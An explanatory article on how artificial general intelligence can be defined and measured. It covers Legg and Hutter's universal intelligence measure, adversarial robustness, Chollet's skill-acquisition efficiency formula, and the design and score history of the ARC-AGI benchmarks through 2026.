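# Defining artificial general intelligence: adversarial robustness, abstract reasoning tests and ARC-AGI

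## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose competence extends beyond any fixed set of tasks. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use around 2002. Several companies now name AGI as their goal, but they and their critics disagree on what a system would have to do to qualify.

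OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the verdicts on it went in opposite directions. Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought it reasonable to call Astra the first model of an "AGI era", as Fortune (2026) reported. Analysts at the research firm Forrester classed it as an early form of "competent" AGI, while the AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*

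Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that a system must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 99.9% with one software set-up and 62.7% with another that let the model keep less of its reasoning from one move to the next. With the first set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It still added "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the environments, unlike the real world, are closed and have deterministic rules.

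OpenAI's Charter has a different standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quoted this definition alongside Astra's scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step business workflows. These scores hardly suggest a system that outperforms people at most paid work, although neither compares Astra with human workers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* noted that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor had on a third benchmark, of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. People who accept all the scores can therefore still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, some citing the way it learns unfamiliar games and others the work it cannot yet do.

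### Skills, new cases and new tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It measures skill, meaning how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it acquired the ability. An operational definition of AGI specifies what to measure and, unlike a benchmark, what result would count as AGI. The phrase "as intelligent as a person" is too vague to be operational. A definition such as "scores above the median human tester on this benchmark" would qualify, although few people would accept it as a definition of intelligence.

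There is a good reason for this reluctance, which *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains with an analogy from mathematics. Suppose mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of statistical tests. Someone could then construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed every test, and mathematicians would have to call it random. The paper concludes that a definition should state the ideal, and that tests should approximate it and improve over time. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, because a developer who knows the tasks can prepare a system for them and raise its score without making it more general.

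A definition also has to settle whether a test should present new cases of a known task or new tasks. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of several hundred papers, gives the usual meaning of generalisation as performance on unseen test scenarios. For a program that recognises cats, an unseen scenario is a new photograph of a cat, which is a new case of a known task. A new task has a rule or goal that the system has not encountered before. As an example, Legg and Hutter wrote that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

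The line between the two is blurred (chess with one altered rule is arguably an odd case of chess), and generality comes in degrees. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), ranked driving as a more general task than chess and pointed to AlphaZero, a single system that mastered several board games, as a step away from narrow AI. Whoever writes a definition must choose how general a system has to be to qualify, which tasks count, whether to use average or worst-case performance, and whether to adjust the score for prior knowledge, training data and computation.

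### Which tasks count: the universal intelligence measure

The most inclusive definition of general intelligence covers all tasks, and Legg and Hutter worked it out mathematically. They started from the informal definition, distilled from dozens of earlier ones, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that takes in those actions and sends back observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one is the best policy with fair coins, but a player who learns will notice if the coins are biased and change their guess. Chess, a school exam or a day's work can also be described this way, with more effort.

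Their measure of an agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol π (pi) stands for the agent and μ (mu) for an environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which Legg and Hutter took to be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The sign Σ means adding up the results over every environment in *E*, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

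Because there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have equal weight. The factor 2 to the power of minus *K*(μ) halves the weight for every extra bit of description, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

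Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and almost nothing anywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and repeats them ranks higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the senses.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. Finding *K*(μ) requires showing that no shorter program produces the same description, but some shorter programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so any practical test can only use a sample of them.

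Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a language of eight symbols, treated each program as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often in random sampling, so they automatically get more weight. To avoid the halting problem, they discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn; about 90% stayed within the limit.

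Their harder problem was the choice of language. The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, and there is no standard machine. In a language built around lists, environments that can be described compactly with lists get more weight, so agents that handle lists well rank higher. Choosing a language therefore means deciding which tasks matter most, even though the definition includes every task. Legg and Hutter had shown that changing the machine alters *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but they conceded that it can still change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. In 2023, *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* still described the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial".

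Other definitions make that decision openly, as OpenAI's does with paid work, but each covers only part of what people mean by intelligence. After Astra's launch, the Australian Computer Society quoted the computer scientist Toby Walsh as saying that ARC-AGI-3 measures one very specific part of AGI. He doubted there would ever be a single test for the whole.

### The average case or the worst

Legg and Hutter's formula is the standard example of an average-case measure. It takes the expected reward within each environment and a weighted sum across environments, so a rare failure lowers the agent's score very little. A cunning opponent is one more environment in *E*, and each extra bit needed to describe the opponent's strategy halves the weight of losing to it.

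Legg and Hutter defended this way of judging agents with an example. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter held that "yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and that a test should on average reward it. This is a sound reason not to blame an agent for a trap it could not have foreseen. The argument is weaker when the agent fails in a situation that a competent agent would have handled, and weaker still when an opponent decides how often that situation comes up.

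Researchers who study adversarial inputs work on failures of that kind. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen, usually by search, to make a particular system fail. The formal version comes from image recognition. With slightly simplified symbols, the definition in Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, is

$$x^{\dagger} = \underset{x' \in B(x,\,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; L(\theta;\, x',\, y)$$

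Here *x* is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and *y* is the correct answer. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written θ (theta). The loss *L* is an error score that grows as the model's output gets further from *y*. *B*(*x*, ε) is the set of inputs within a distance ε (epsilon) of *x*, and *x*′ is any member of that set, such as a slightly altered copy of the photograph. "Argmax" means the member with the largest loss, which is called *x*†.

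Tocchetti and colleagues list three ways to measure distance: the number of values that differ between the two inputs, the straight-line distance between them, and the largest change to any single value. With any of these measures, ε has to be small, because the definition relies on *y* remaining the right answer. A photograph of a cat with a few imperceptible changes still shows a cat. With a large enough ε, the altered picture could show a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer.

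If the loss is low even at *x*†, the model is robust around *x*. A search may miss the true maximum, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Tocchetti and colleagues reserve "certified robustness" for a guarantee that the classification stays stable throughout a given range. They also distinguish adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which is the ability to cope with accidental disturbances such as grain in a photograph taken in poor light. They found the word "robustness" on its own "ill-defined" in the literature.

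The formula works well for images but poorly for board games, because a player can make any legal move but cannot change a position by some small ε. In the wider sense, an adversarial input is any legal input, found by search, on which the system fails. This definition replaces *B*(*x*, ε) with the set of legal inputs and does not use distance. It includes the positions in which amateurs beat superhuman Go programs.

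A program's average performance can be much better than its worst case. A hypothetical program wins every board game it plays, except that it always loses when one particular formation appears. In ordinary play the formation appears in one game in 1,000, so the program wins 99.9% of its games, compared with 100% for a program without the flaw. A tester who plays 500 games has about a 61% chance of never seeing the formation, and would need to play roughly 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

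Then an opponent discovers the formation and learns to create it in 95 games out of 100. The program now wins 5% of its games, although its code is unchanged. The opponent does not otherwise need to be good at the game.

Which figure a buyer should care about depends on who controls the situations the program faces. If nobody does, the buyer will get 99.9%. If rivals can study the program freely and play it repeatedly, 5% is closer to the truth. We can't infer from either figure whether the flaw is an isolated gap in a sound understanding of the game, or a sign that the program learned something other than the game that had worked until then. People who disagree about what adversarial failures mean for general intelligence mostly disagree about which of these explanations is right.

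### Adjusting for knowledge, data and computation

Two systems can get the same test score even if one was trained on thousands of similar problems and the other worked out the answers without that training. A score that measures only skill doesn't distinguish between them.

Legg and Hutter chose not to adjust their measure of intelligence for the amount of computation an agent uses. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They did want the measure to be sensitive to how quickly an agent learns from what it has seen, and believed that it was. They thought solving a hard problem immediately depends largely on experience, and that an agent with enough time can succeed by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes little intelligence.

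ARC Prize makes a similar choice when it counts the actions that a player needs in an unfamiliar environment. In the favourable set-up, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people. A comparison by cost is harder to interpret because two defensible estimates of the human cost differ by a factor of about 19,000. ARC Prize's human testers cost about 12.78 dollars per game in fees, or 0.067 cents if one counts only the electricity that would power a brain for that long.

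Counting actions and dollars leaves out what the player knew before the first move, whether from a person's childhood or a model's training data. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, accounts for this by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

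## General intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

Chollet (2019) set out this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also introduced the first ARC test. He proposed judging a machine by how little help it needs to learn something new. He was arguing against a long-standing view expressed by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who in 1968 described the field as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. According to *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025), this view still underpins many systems that are very good at one task and can do nothing else.

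### Why skill alone proves little

Developers can raise a program's score on a task a long way without making it better at anything else, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. One way is to add training data. Given enough examples, a program only has to store each situation with the right response and look up the nearest match, and its score will rise as the table grows. The other way is to build in knowledge, such as the opening moves and rules for valuing positions that programmers wrote into chess engines.

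Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess openings or has time to play a hundred million games, so a person who plays well has probably learned efficiently. A machine's developers can build in the openings or have it play that many games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's standing account of its definition, concludes that when a system has task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures how clever its developers were.

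One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a system that beat champion players of the video game Dota 2 after far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to win. Practice had made the system play very well, but it apparently still couldn't adjust much to unfamiliar strategies.

If a system can become skilled at any single task given enough training data or built-in knowledge, then success at one task does not demonstrate intelligence. Chollet allowed one exception, a task that consists of learning other, unfamiliar tasks, and he designed ARC to be that kind of task.

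### Levels of generalisation

Chollet ranked systems by how far they can go beyond the cases they were prepared for.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that the programmer worked out in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the best reply to every position |
| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
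| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee | A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

In 2019 he placed most successful machine learning at the local level. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) quotes his description of the extreme level as "adaptation to unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains". From the broad level up, the new cases are ones that nobody could have listed beforehand.

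Chollet also called the local level "robustness", which can be confused with adversarial robustness. He meant that a system handles new examples from the same source as its training data. This is an average-case property and is weaker than resistance to an adversary. The higher levels do not guarantee such resistance either, since a system could learn many new tasks quickly and still have weaknesses in each that an opponent could find.

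The paper also distinguishes tasks that are new only to a program from tasks that are new to its developers too. If the developers already know a task, they may have designed the program with it in mind. Chollet therefore asked for developer-aware generalisation, meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

In an experiment with ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one environment when it ran inside a harness, the software around a model in a test, that people had written by hand for environments they knew. With the same kind of help, it scored 0% on an unfamiliar environment, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Much of the competence in the first result evidently came from the people who wrote the harness, though two environments are a small sample.

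The usual way to test for developer-aware generalisation is to keep tasks secret. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee say the original ARC has 100 hidden tasks for this purpose. But developers still know the format and the general kind of puzzle, and can prepare a system for both. How far such preparation explains high ARC-AGI scores is a separate question.

### The efficiency formula

Besides prior knowledge and experience, Chollet's full definition takes account of the scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration, and of each task's generalisation difficulty. Priors are whatever the system knows before training starts. With slightly simplified symbols, his formula is

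$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\operatorname{Avg}}\left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

*T* is a task, and θ (theta) is the skill level required on it. The weight ω (omega) is how much the evaluator values success at that task. *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback the system receives in training, and Pr(*C*) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill level, so a system that reaches that level half the time gets half the credit.

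The fraction at the end contains generalisation difficulty (*GD*), priors (*P*) and experience (*E*). Chollet measured all three with algorithmic complexity, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter wrote as *K* and he wrote as *H*. The complexity of *s* when the program has *r* to work from is *H*(*s* | *r*). Generalisation difficulty is

$$GD_{T,C} = \frac{H(\text{Sol}_T \mid \text{TrainSol}_{T,C})}{H(\text{Sol}_T)}$$

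Sol is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the final test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. *GD* is the share of Sol that TrainSol does not provide. It is close to 0 if TrainSol also passes the test, and close to 1 if TrainSol does not help with the test. Because *GD* is in the numerator, a system gets almost no credit for learning a task whose test only repeats the training.

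Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start:

$$P_T = \frac{H(\text{Sol}_T) - H(\text{Sol}_T \mid \text{system at the start})}{H(\text{Sol}_T)}$$

Experience is the share of the solution that comes from the training data. Chollet measured how much the new data at each step shorten the part of the solution that the system still lacks, then added up these reductions. Data that are irrelevant or already familiar add nothing to the total. Training a language model on every French novel therefore does not lower its score on a puzzle about coloured squares unless something in the novels helps solve it.

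A simplified example of the fraction compares two systems, A and B, on one task with a weight of 1 and a required skill of 0.9, which both systems always reach. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and the best training-time program leaves 800 of them unexplained, so *GD* is 0.8. Both systems start with 100 bits of the solution. Each training example supplies another 10 bits, though in practice later examples would usually add less. A needs 20 examples and B needs 80.

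| System | Priors | Experience | Skill × *GD* ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 2.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8 |

All three have the same skill, but A rates three times as high as B. System C learns from only ten examples, fewer than A, but rates no higher than B because its developers built 800 bits of the solution into it. Learning from few examples is therefore not enough to show intelligence under this definition.

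The comparison also assumes that *GD* stays the same however many examples a system gets. If B's 80 examples covered the test cases so well that *GD* fell to 0.2, B's result would drop to 0.2 and A would rate twelve times as high. The numbers are meaningful only relative to one another.

The formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet left out computation, time and energy, though he noted that each could matter in some settings. A system that takes a week to learn a skill from three examples therefore scores the same as one that learns it from the same examples in a second.

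### What happens when the formula cannot be computed

Nobody has calculated this quantity for a real system, and Gurevich (2024) explains in *On a measure of intelligence* why nobody will. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, *H* is uncomputable, and no program can estimate it to within a fixed margin for every case. A file compressor gives an upper limit on *H*, but a ratio of two upper limits can be above or below the true ratio.

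His other criticism concerns the choice of programming language, which is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure. Gurevich points out that changing the language can alter *H* by a constant that may be enormous, and Chollet's formula divides one complexity by another. In his example, the numerator of *GD* is 1 and the denominator is 100, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. If a second language makes every complexity a million higher, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. The same task goes from needing hardly any generalisation to needing almost the maximum.

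The example uses a contrived language, and the constant would matter far less for a task whose solution is billions of bits long. Gurevich also accepts that someone could, in principle, fix one language in advance and choose it to contain as little built-in information as possible. But the solutions to small grid puzzles are short, so the choice of language could matter a good deal for the tasks that Chollet had in mind.

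Gurevich thinks Chollet's idea survives the failure of the formula, because the approach never really depended on algorithmic complexity, which can still serve as motivation. That seems right. However, without numbers for *GD*, *P* and *E*, the definition can explain why a comparison between two systems is unfair but cannot give the corrected result. Chollet acknowledged a similar limitation in ARC, listing among its weaknesses that "generalization is not quantified".

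A practical test has to control a system's priors and experience instead of measuring them. Hidden tasks keep developers from preparing the answers, and a small number of examples limits experience. In ARC-AGI-3, the number of actions a system takes is a rough substitute for a measure of its experience, and ARC Prize compares this number with that of first-time human players. Chollet controlled priors by restricting the prior knowledge that the tasks require.

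### Core knowledge

Developmental psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke, have found that people have certain basic notions at birth or acquire them very early, without being taught. A test that compares people with machines therefore cannot assume that both start with nothing. Chollet called these notions core knowledge and proposed that such a test should require no other knowledge.

He used four groups of notions. People see the world as separate objects that persist and affect one another when they touch. They see some objects as agents that pursue goals. They can count and do simple arithmetic with small numbers. They also understand basic geometry, such as lines, symmetry and whether one thing is inside another. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe ARC puzzles that use these notions, through shapes that grow until they hit something, the shortest path through a maze, sorting by size,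 and rotation.

Questions in written English would be unsuitable for testing general intelligence, because they would penalise people who do not know English and any AI system without extensive training on text. ARC Prize relates this to psychology's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which draws on accumulated knowledge. Its tests are meant to measure only fluid intelligence.

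Restricting tasks to those that need only core knowledge doesn't stop a test-taker from using other knowledge. In 2019, Chollet held that a system with more built-in knowledge than people have should not be compared with them on such a test, since the extra knowledge might explain its score. Read literally, that rules out a straightforward comparison between people and today's language models, which have trained on much of the internet, including discussions of ARC puzzles. ARC Prize takes the more relaxed view that extra knowledge gives little advantage if the tasks are new and need only core knowledge. This is an empirical claim, and the design of the test cannot guarantee that it is true.

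There is also no agreed list of core knowledge in a form a computer can use. Spelke and her co-author Katherine Kinzler suggested that there may be a fifth system, for representing social partners, and Chollet admitted that ARC might not capture even the other four very well. Programmers have to make their own choices. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built an ARC solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs guided by hand-written detectors for core notions. An earlier prize-winning program combined 142 hand-written functions for transforming grids. Either program could be said to contain only core knowledge, but deciding which functions are worth writing for these puzzles takes knowledge of the puzzles.

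### Why people set the scope

The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation methods, shows that no method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. This seems to threaten any idea of general intelligence. In a small version of the problem, a program sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-digit sequences, and each three-digit opening is followed by a 0 in one of them and a 1 in another, so every prediction rule is right in exactly 8 of the 16.

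Chollet accepted the theorem and concluded that intelligence is always relative to some scope of tasks. The problems people meet come from a world with regularities, not from a random selection of all possible problems, so a system that exploits those regularities can do better on them than other systems. Chollet's measure avoids the theorem by covering only tasks that people can learn, much as Legg and Hutter's does by giving simple environments more weight.

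On this view, human abilities are broad but specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, a version of the travelling salesman problem. But they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes next to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are similar in form, but only finding a short route resembles something people have always needed to do.

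One could object that defining intelligence by human tasks confuses human abilities with intelligence in general. A machine that learned to control a fusion reactor with extraordinary efficiency, but could not learn to sort shapes by size, would score poorly. Chollet replied that every measure needs a scope, that people can only recognise and evaluate intelligence within a scope they understand, and that a human-centred scope is therefore legitimate if its users state it openly. This is a good defence of the measure, but it might still fail to identify some highly capable systems.

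Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who received the 2010 Turing Award, made a different objection when Gurevich asked him about the definition. He agreed that Chollet had a model but asked "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" He thought the everyday notion of intelligence was too broad for any model to be shown to match it. Gurevich doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

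Under Chollet's definition, an experienced doctor who knows a great deal but learns slowly is less intelligent than a quick student who knows nothing yet, though many people would say the opposite. Chollet can answer that he is naming the ability that both of them use to acquire knowledge. That ability is real, and OpenAI Five seems to have lacked it, but Valiant's question shows that other researchers need not call it "intelligence".

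### From a scale to a finishing line

Chollet's formula provides a scale but no point at which a system becomes AGI. ARC Prize sets that point at the human level, defining AGI on its standing page as a system that can match human learning efficiency. Its September 2026 wording extends this to "any" skill that a human can acquire. A system that matched people on puzzles but could not learn to run a shop would fail the newer definition. Neither definition specifies whether efficiency means fewer examples, fewer actions or less computation.

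No one can test a system on every skill a human can acquire, so Chollet has also offered a practical criterion. He holds that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize designs its tests on the same principle. It argues that the human mind is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and that a task that is effortless for people but hard for machines points to something fundamental that the machines lack. On this view, problems that require a doctorate are less revealing, because specialised training may explain success at them.

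This criterion describes an adversarial search over tasks instead of inputs. A designer of ARC-AGI tasks looks for the task on which AI does worst. Requiring that ordinary people find the task easy keeps it fair, much as the limit ε does in an attack on an image classifier. Chollet came close to this description in 2019, when he suggested that a "teacher" program might one day generate new tasks that challenge a particular system but remain solvable.

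Designers may run out of ideas while such tasks still exist, just as an attacker may miss an input that would have worked. A single good task is enough to show that a gap remains, but the claim that nobody can make such tasks also covers tasks that people might devise in the future. Neither Chollet nor ARC Prize has stated how long the search must fail before that claim should be accepted.

In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test within months, but ARC Prize did not call it AGI. ARC Prize said that its series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. This position is consistent because passing one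 test ends the search for remaining gaps only if no further test is possible, though critics could take it for moving the goalposts. It also means that no score on an existing ARC-AGI test can establish that a system is AGI.

Case and Danger say that the next test, ARC-AGI-4, will cover open-ended innovation. ARC Prize will have to find kinds of innovation that ordinary people manage easily. If the test required talents that most people lack, failing it would no longer show that a system falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

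## How the ARC-AGI tests work and how scores have risen

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles made of coloured squares, while ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games. Five years passed before any competition entry solved half of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The best score rose from about 3% to 90% in 14 months on ARC-AGI-2, and from below 1% to 30% in four months on ARC-AGI-3.

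### The grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually comes with two to six demonstrations, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains. Each demonstration shows a starting grid and the result of applying a rule to it. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver then gets another starting grid and has to produce the result without being told the rule, which is different for every puzzle.

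A made-up puzzle has two demonstrations and a test grid. In the first demonstration, the starting grid is black except for a blue block of four cells on the left and a single red cell on the right. Only the blue block remains in the result. Several rules would explain this: keep whatever is blue, keep whatever is on the left, delete anything red, or keep the largest shape. The second demonstration starts with one blue cell on the left and a green bar of three cells on the right, and only the green bar remains. Of the four rules, only "keep the largest shape" fits both demonstrations. The test grid contains two yellow cells side by side, a red L of five cells and a blue bar of three. The answer is the red L, in its original position, on a black grid.

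An answer counts only if the grid is the right size and every cell is the right colour. Solvers get two attempts at each test grid. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, because even a six-by-six grid has 10^36 possible colourings.

Anyone can download the public puzzles and use them to develop a program. Official scores come from hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize divides into two sets. It uses the semi-private set to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the puzzles leak. Competition entries run offline on the fully private set. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the sets so that a score on one would predict the score on another.

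### Three ways of solving them

The first method that worked was a search over short programs. In 2020, Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, held a contest on ARC-AGI-1 that attracted 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An entry of this kind has a library of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid, recolouring a shape or keeping only the largest shape. It tries combinations of these operations on the starting grids in the demonstrations. When a combination reproduces all the results, the entry applies it to the test grid.

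The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. A library of 142 operations allows about 20,000 sequences of two operations and about 400 million sequences of four. The program also fails on any puzzle that needs an operation its author did not think of. But a guided search can be very cheap. Case and Danger's program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of about 0.0035 cents per puzzle.

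A neural network normally learns from thousands of examples, but an ARC puzzle provides only a few. Test-time training addresses this by training the network further on the puzzle it has to solve. The developers first train a network on many similar puzzles. For each new puzzle, the software hides the output of one example, trains the network to predict it from the other examples, and repeats this with each example in turn. Three examples give three such exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids increases this to 24, and swapping colours produces many more. The adjusted network then predicts the answer for the test grid.

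This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set in the 2024 competition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of solving methods, lists a slightly higher score, 55.5%, for the team MindsAI. Cognizant trained a small network, with 75 million parameters, on only ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The same network scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant reported both of its scores itself.

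Large language models that answered straight away made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, and the technical report says this was still true of the latest such models in March 2026. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so they can propose a rule for a puzzle, test it on a demonstration and try another if the result is wrong. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation.

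Developers can add a similar loop outside the model, which ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. Their software prompts the model for a candidate solution, often a short program, and runs it on the demonstrations. If the results are wrong, the software returns the errors to the model and prompts it for a better version. This is still a search over programs, but the language model generates the candidates, so the software does not have to try millions of combinations.

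### ARC-AGI-2 and its record

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format but requires more reasoning per puzzle. ARC Prize designed it to resist brute-force search and included kinds of puzzle that reasoning models were getting wrong (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). Some use shapes as symbols, like the marks in a map's key. Others combine several rules that affect one another, or have a rule that changes with context. The same models could consistently find and apply the rules when a puzzle had only one or very few.

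To check that people could solve the puzzles, ARC Prize tested 400 people on 1,417 candidates, with nine or ten people attempting each. It kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore applies to the group as a whole. An individual could score well below 100%, because a puzzle could qualify even if eight out of ten people failed it.

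People spent an average of about 2.3 minutes on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle according to the 2025 account, but 5 minutes according to the technical report on ARC-AGI-3. Both figures are several times the 30-second average that the report gives for ARC-AGI-1. Participants' performance had no clear relationship with any of the background factors they reported.

In May 2025 the best models solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2, while comparable models scored between 20% and 50% on ARC-AGI-1. That year's competition ended in November, and NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won with a score of 24%. The team took a model with 4 billion parameters, trained it on artificially generated puzzles and added test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the cost as 20 cents per puzzle.

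Bigger models scored higher and cost more. In its December results, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for 2.20 dollars per puzzle. A refinement loop from the company Poetiq scored about 16 percentage points higher, at 54%, but cost about 14 times as much, at 30 dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost instead of only ranking them.

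By July 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-2 were almost as high as those on ARC-AGI-1. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90% on both, at a cost per puzzle that Alberto called negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to discover the relevant information, which a grid puzzle provides from the start. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and which actions are available, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action per turn. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game doesn't change until the model acts, so quick reactions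 are no advantage.

In the game cd82, the player controls a container of paint and can see a small picture in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another pours the paint. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess that the aim is to reproduce the picture, and work out that the container must face the right way before pouring. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the turning key by its fourth step and the pouring key by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

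The games have several levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize set up a small studio to make the games. The designers could not use letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go", because these go beyond core knowledge.

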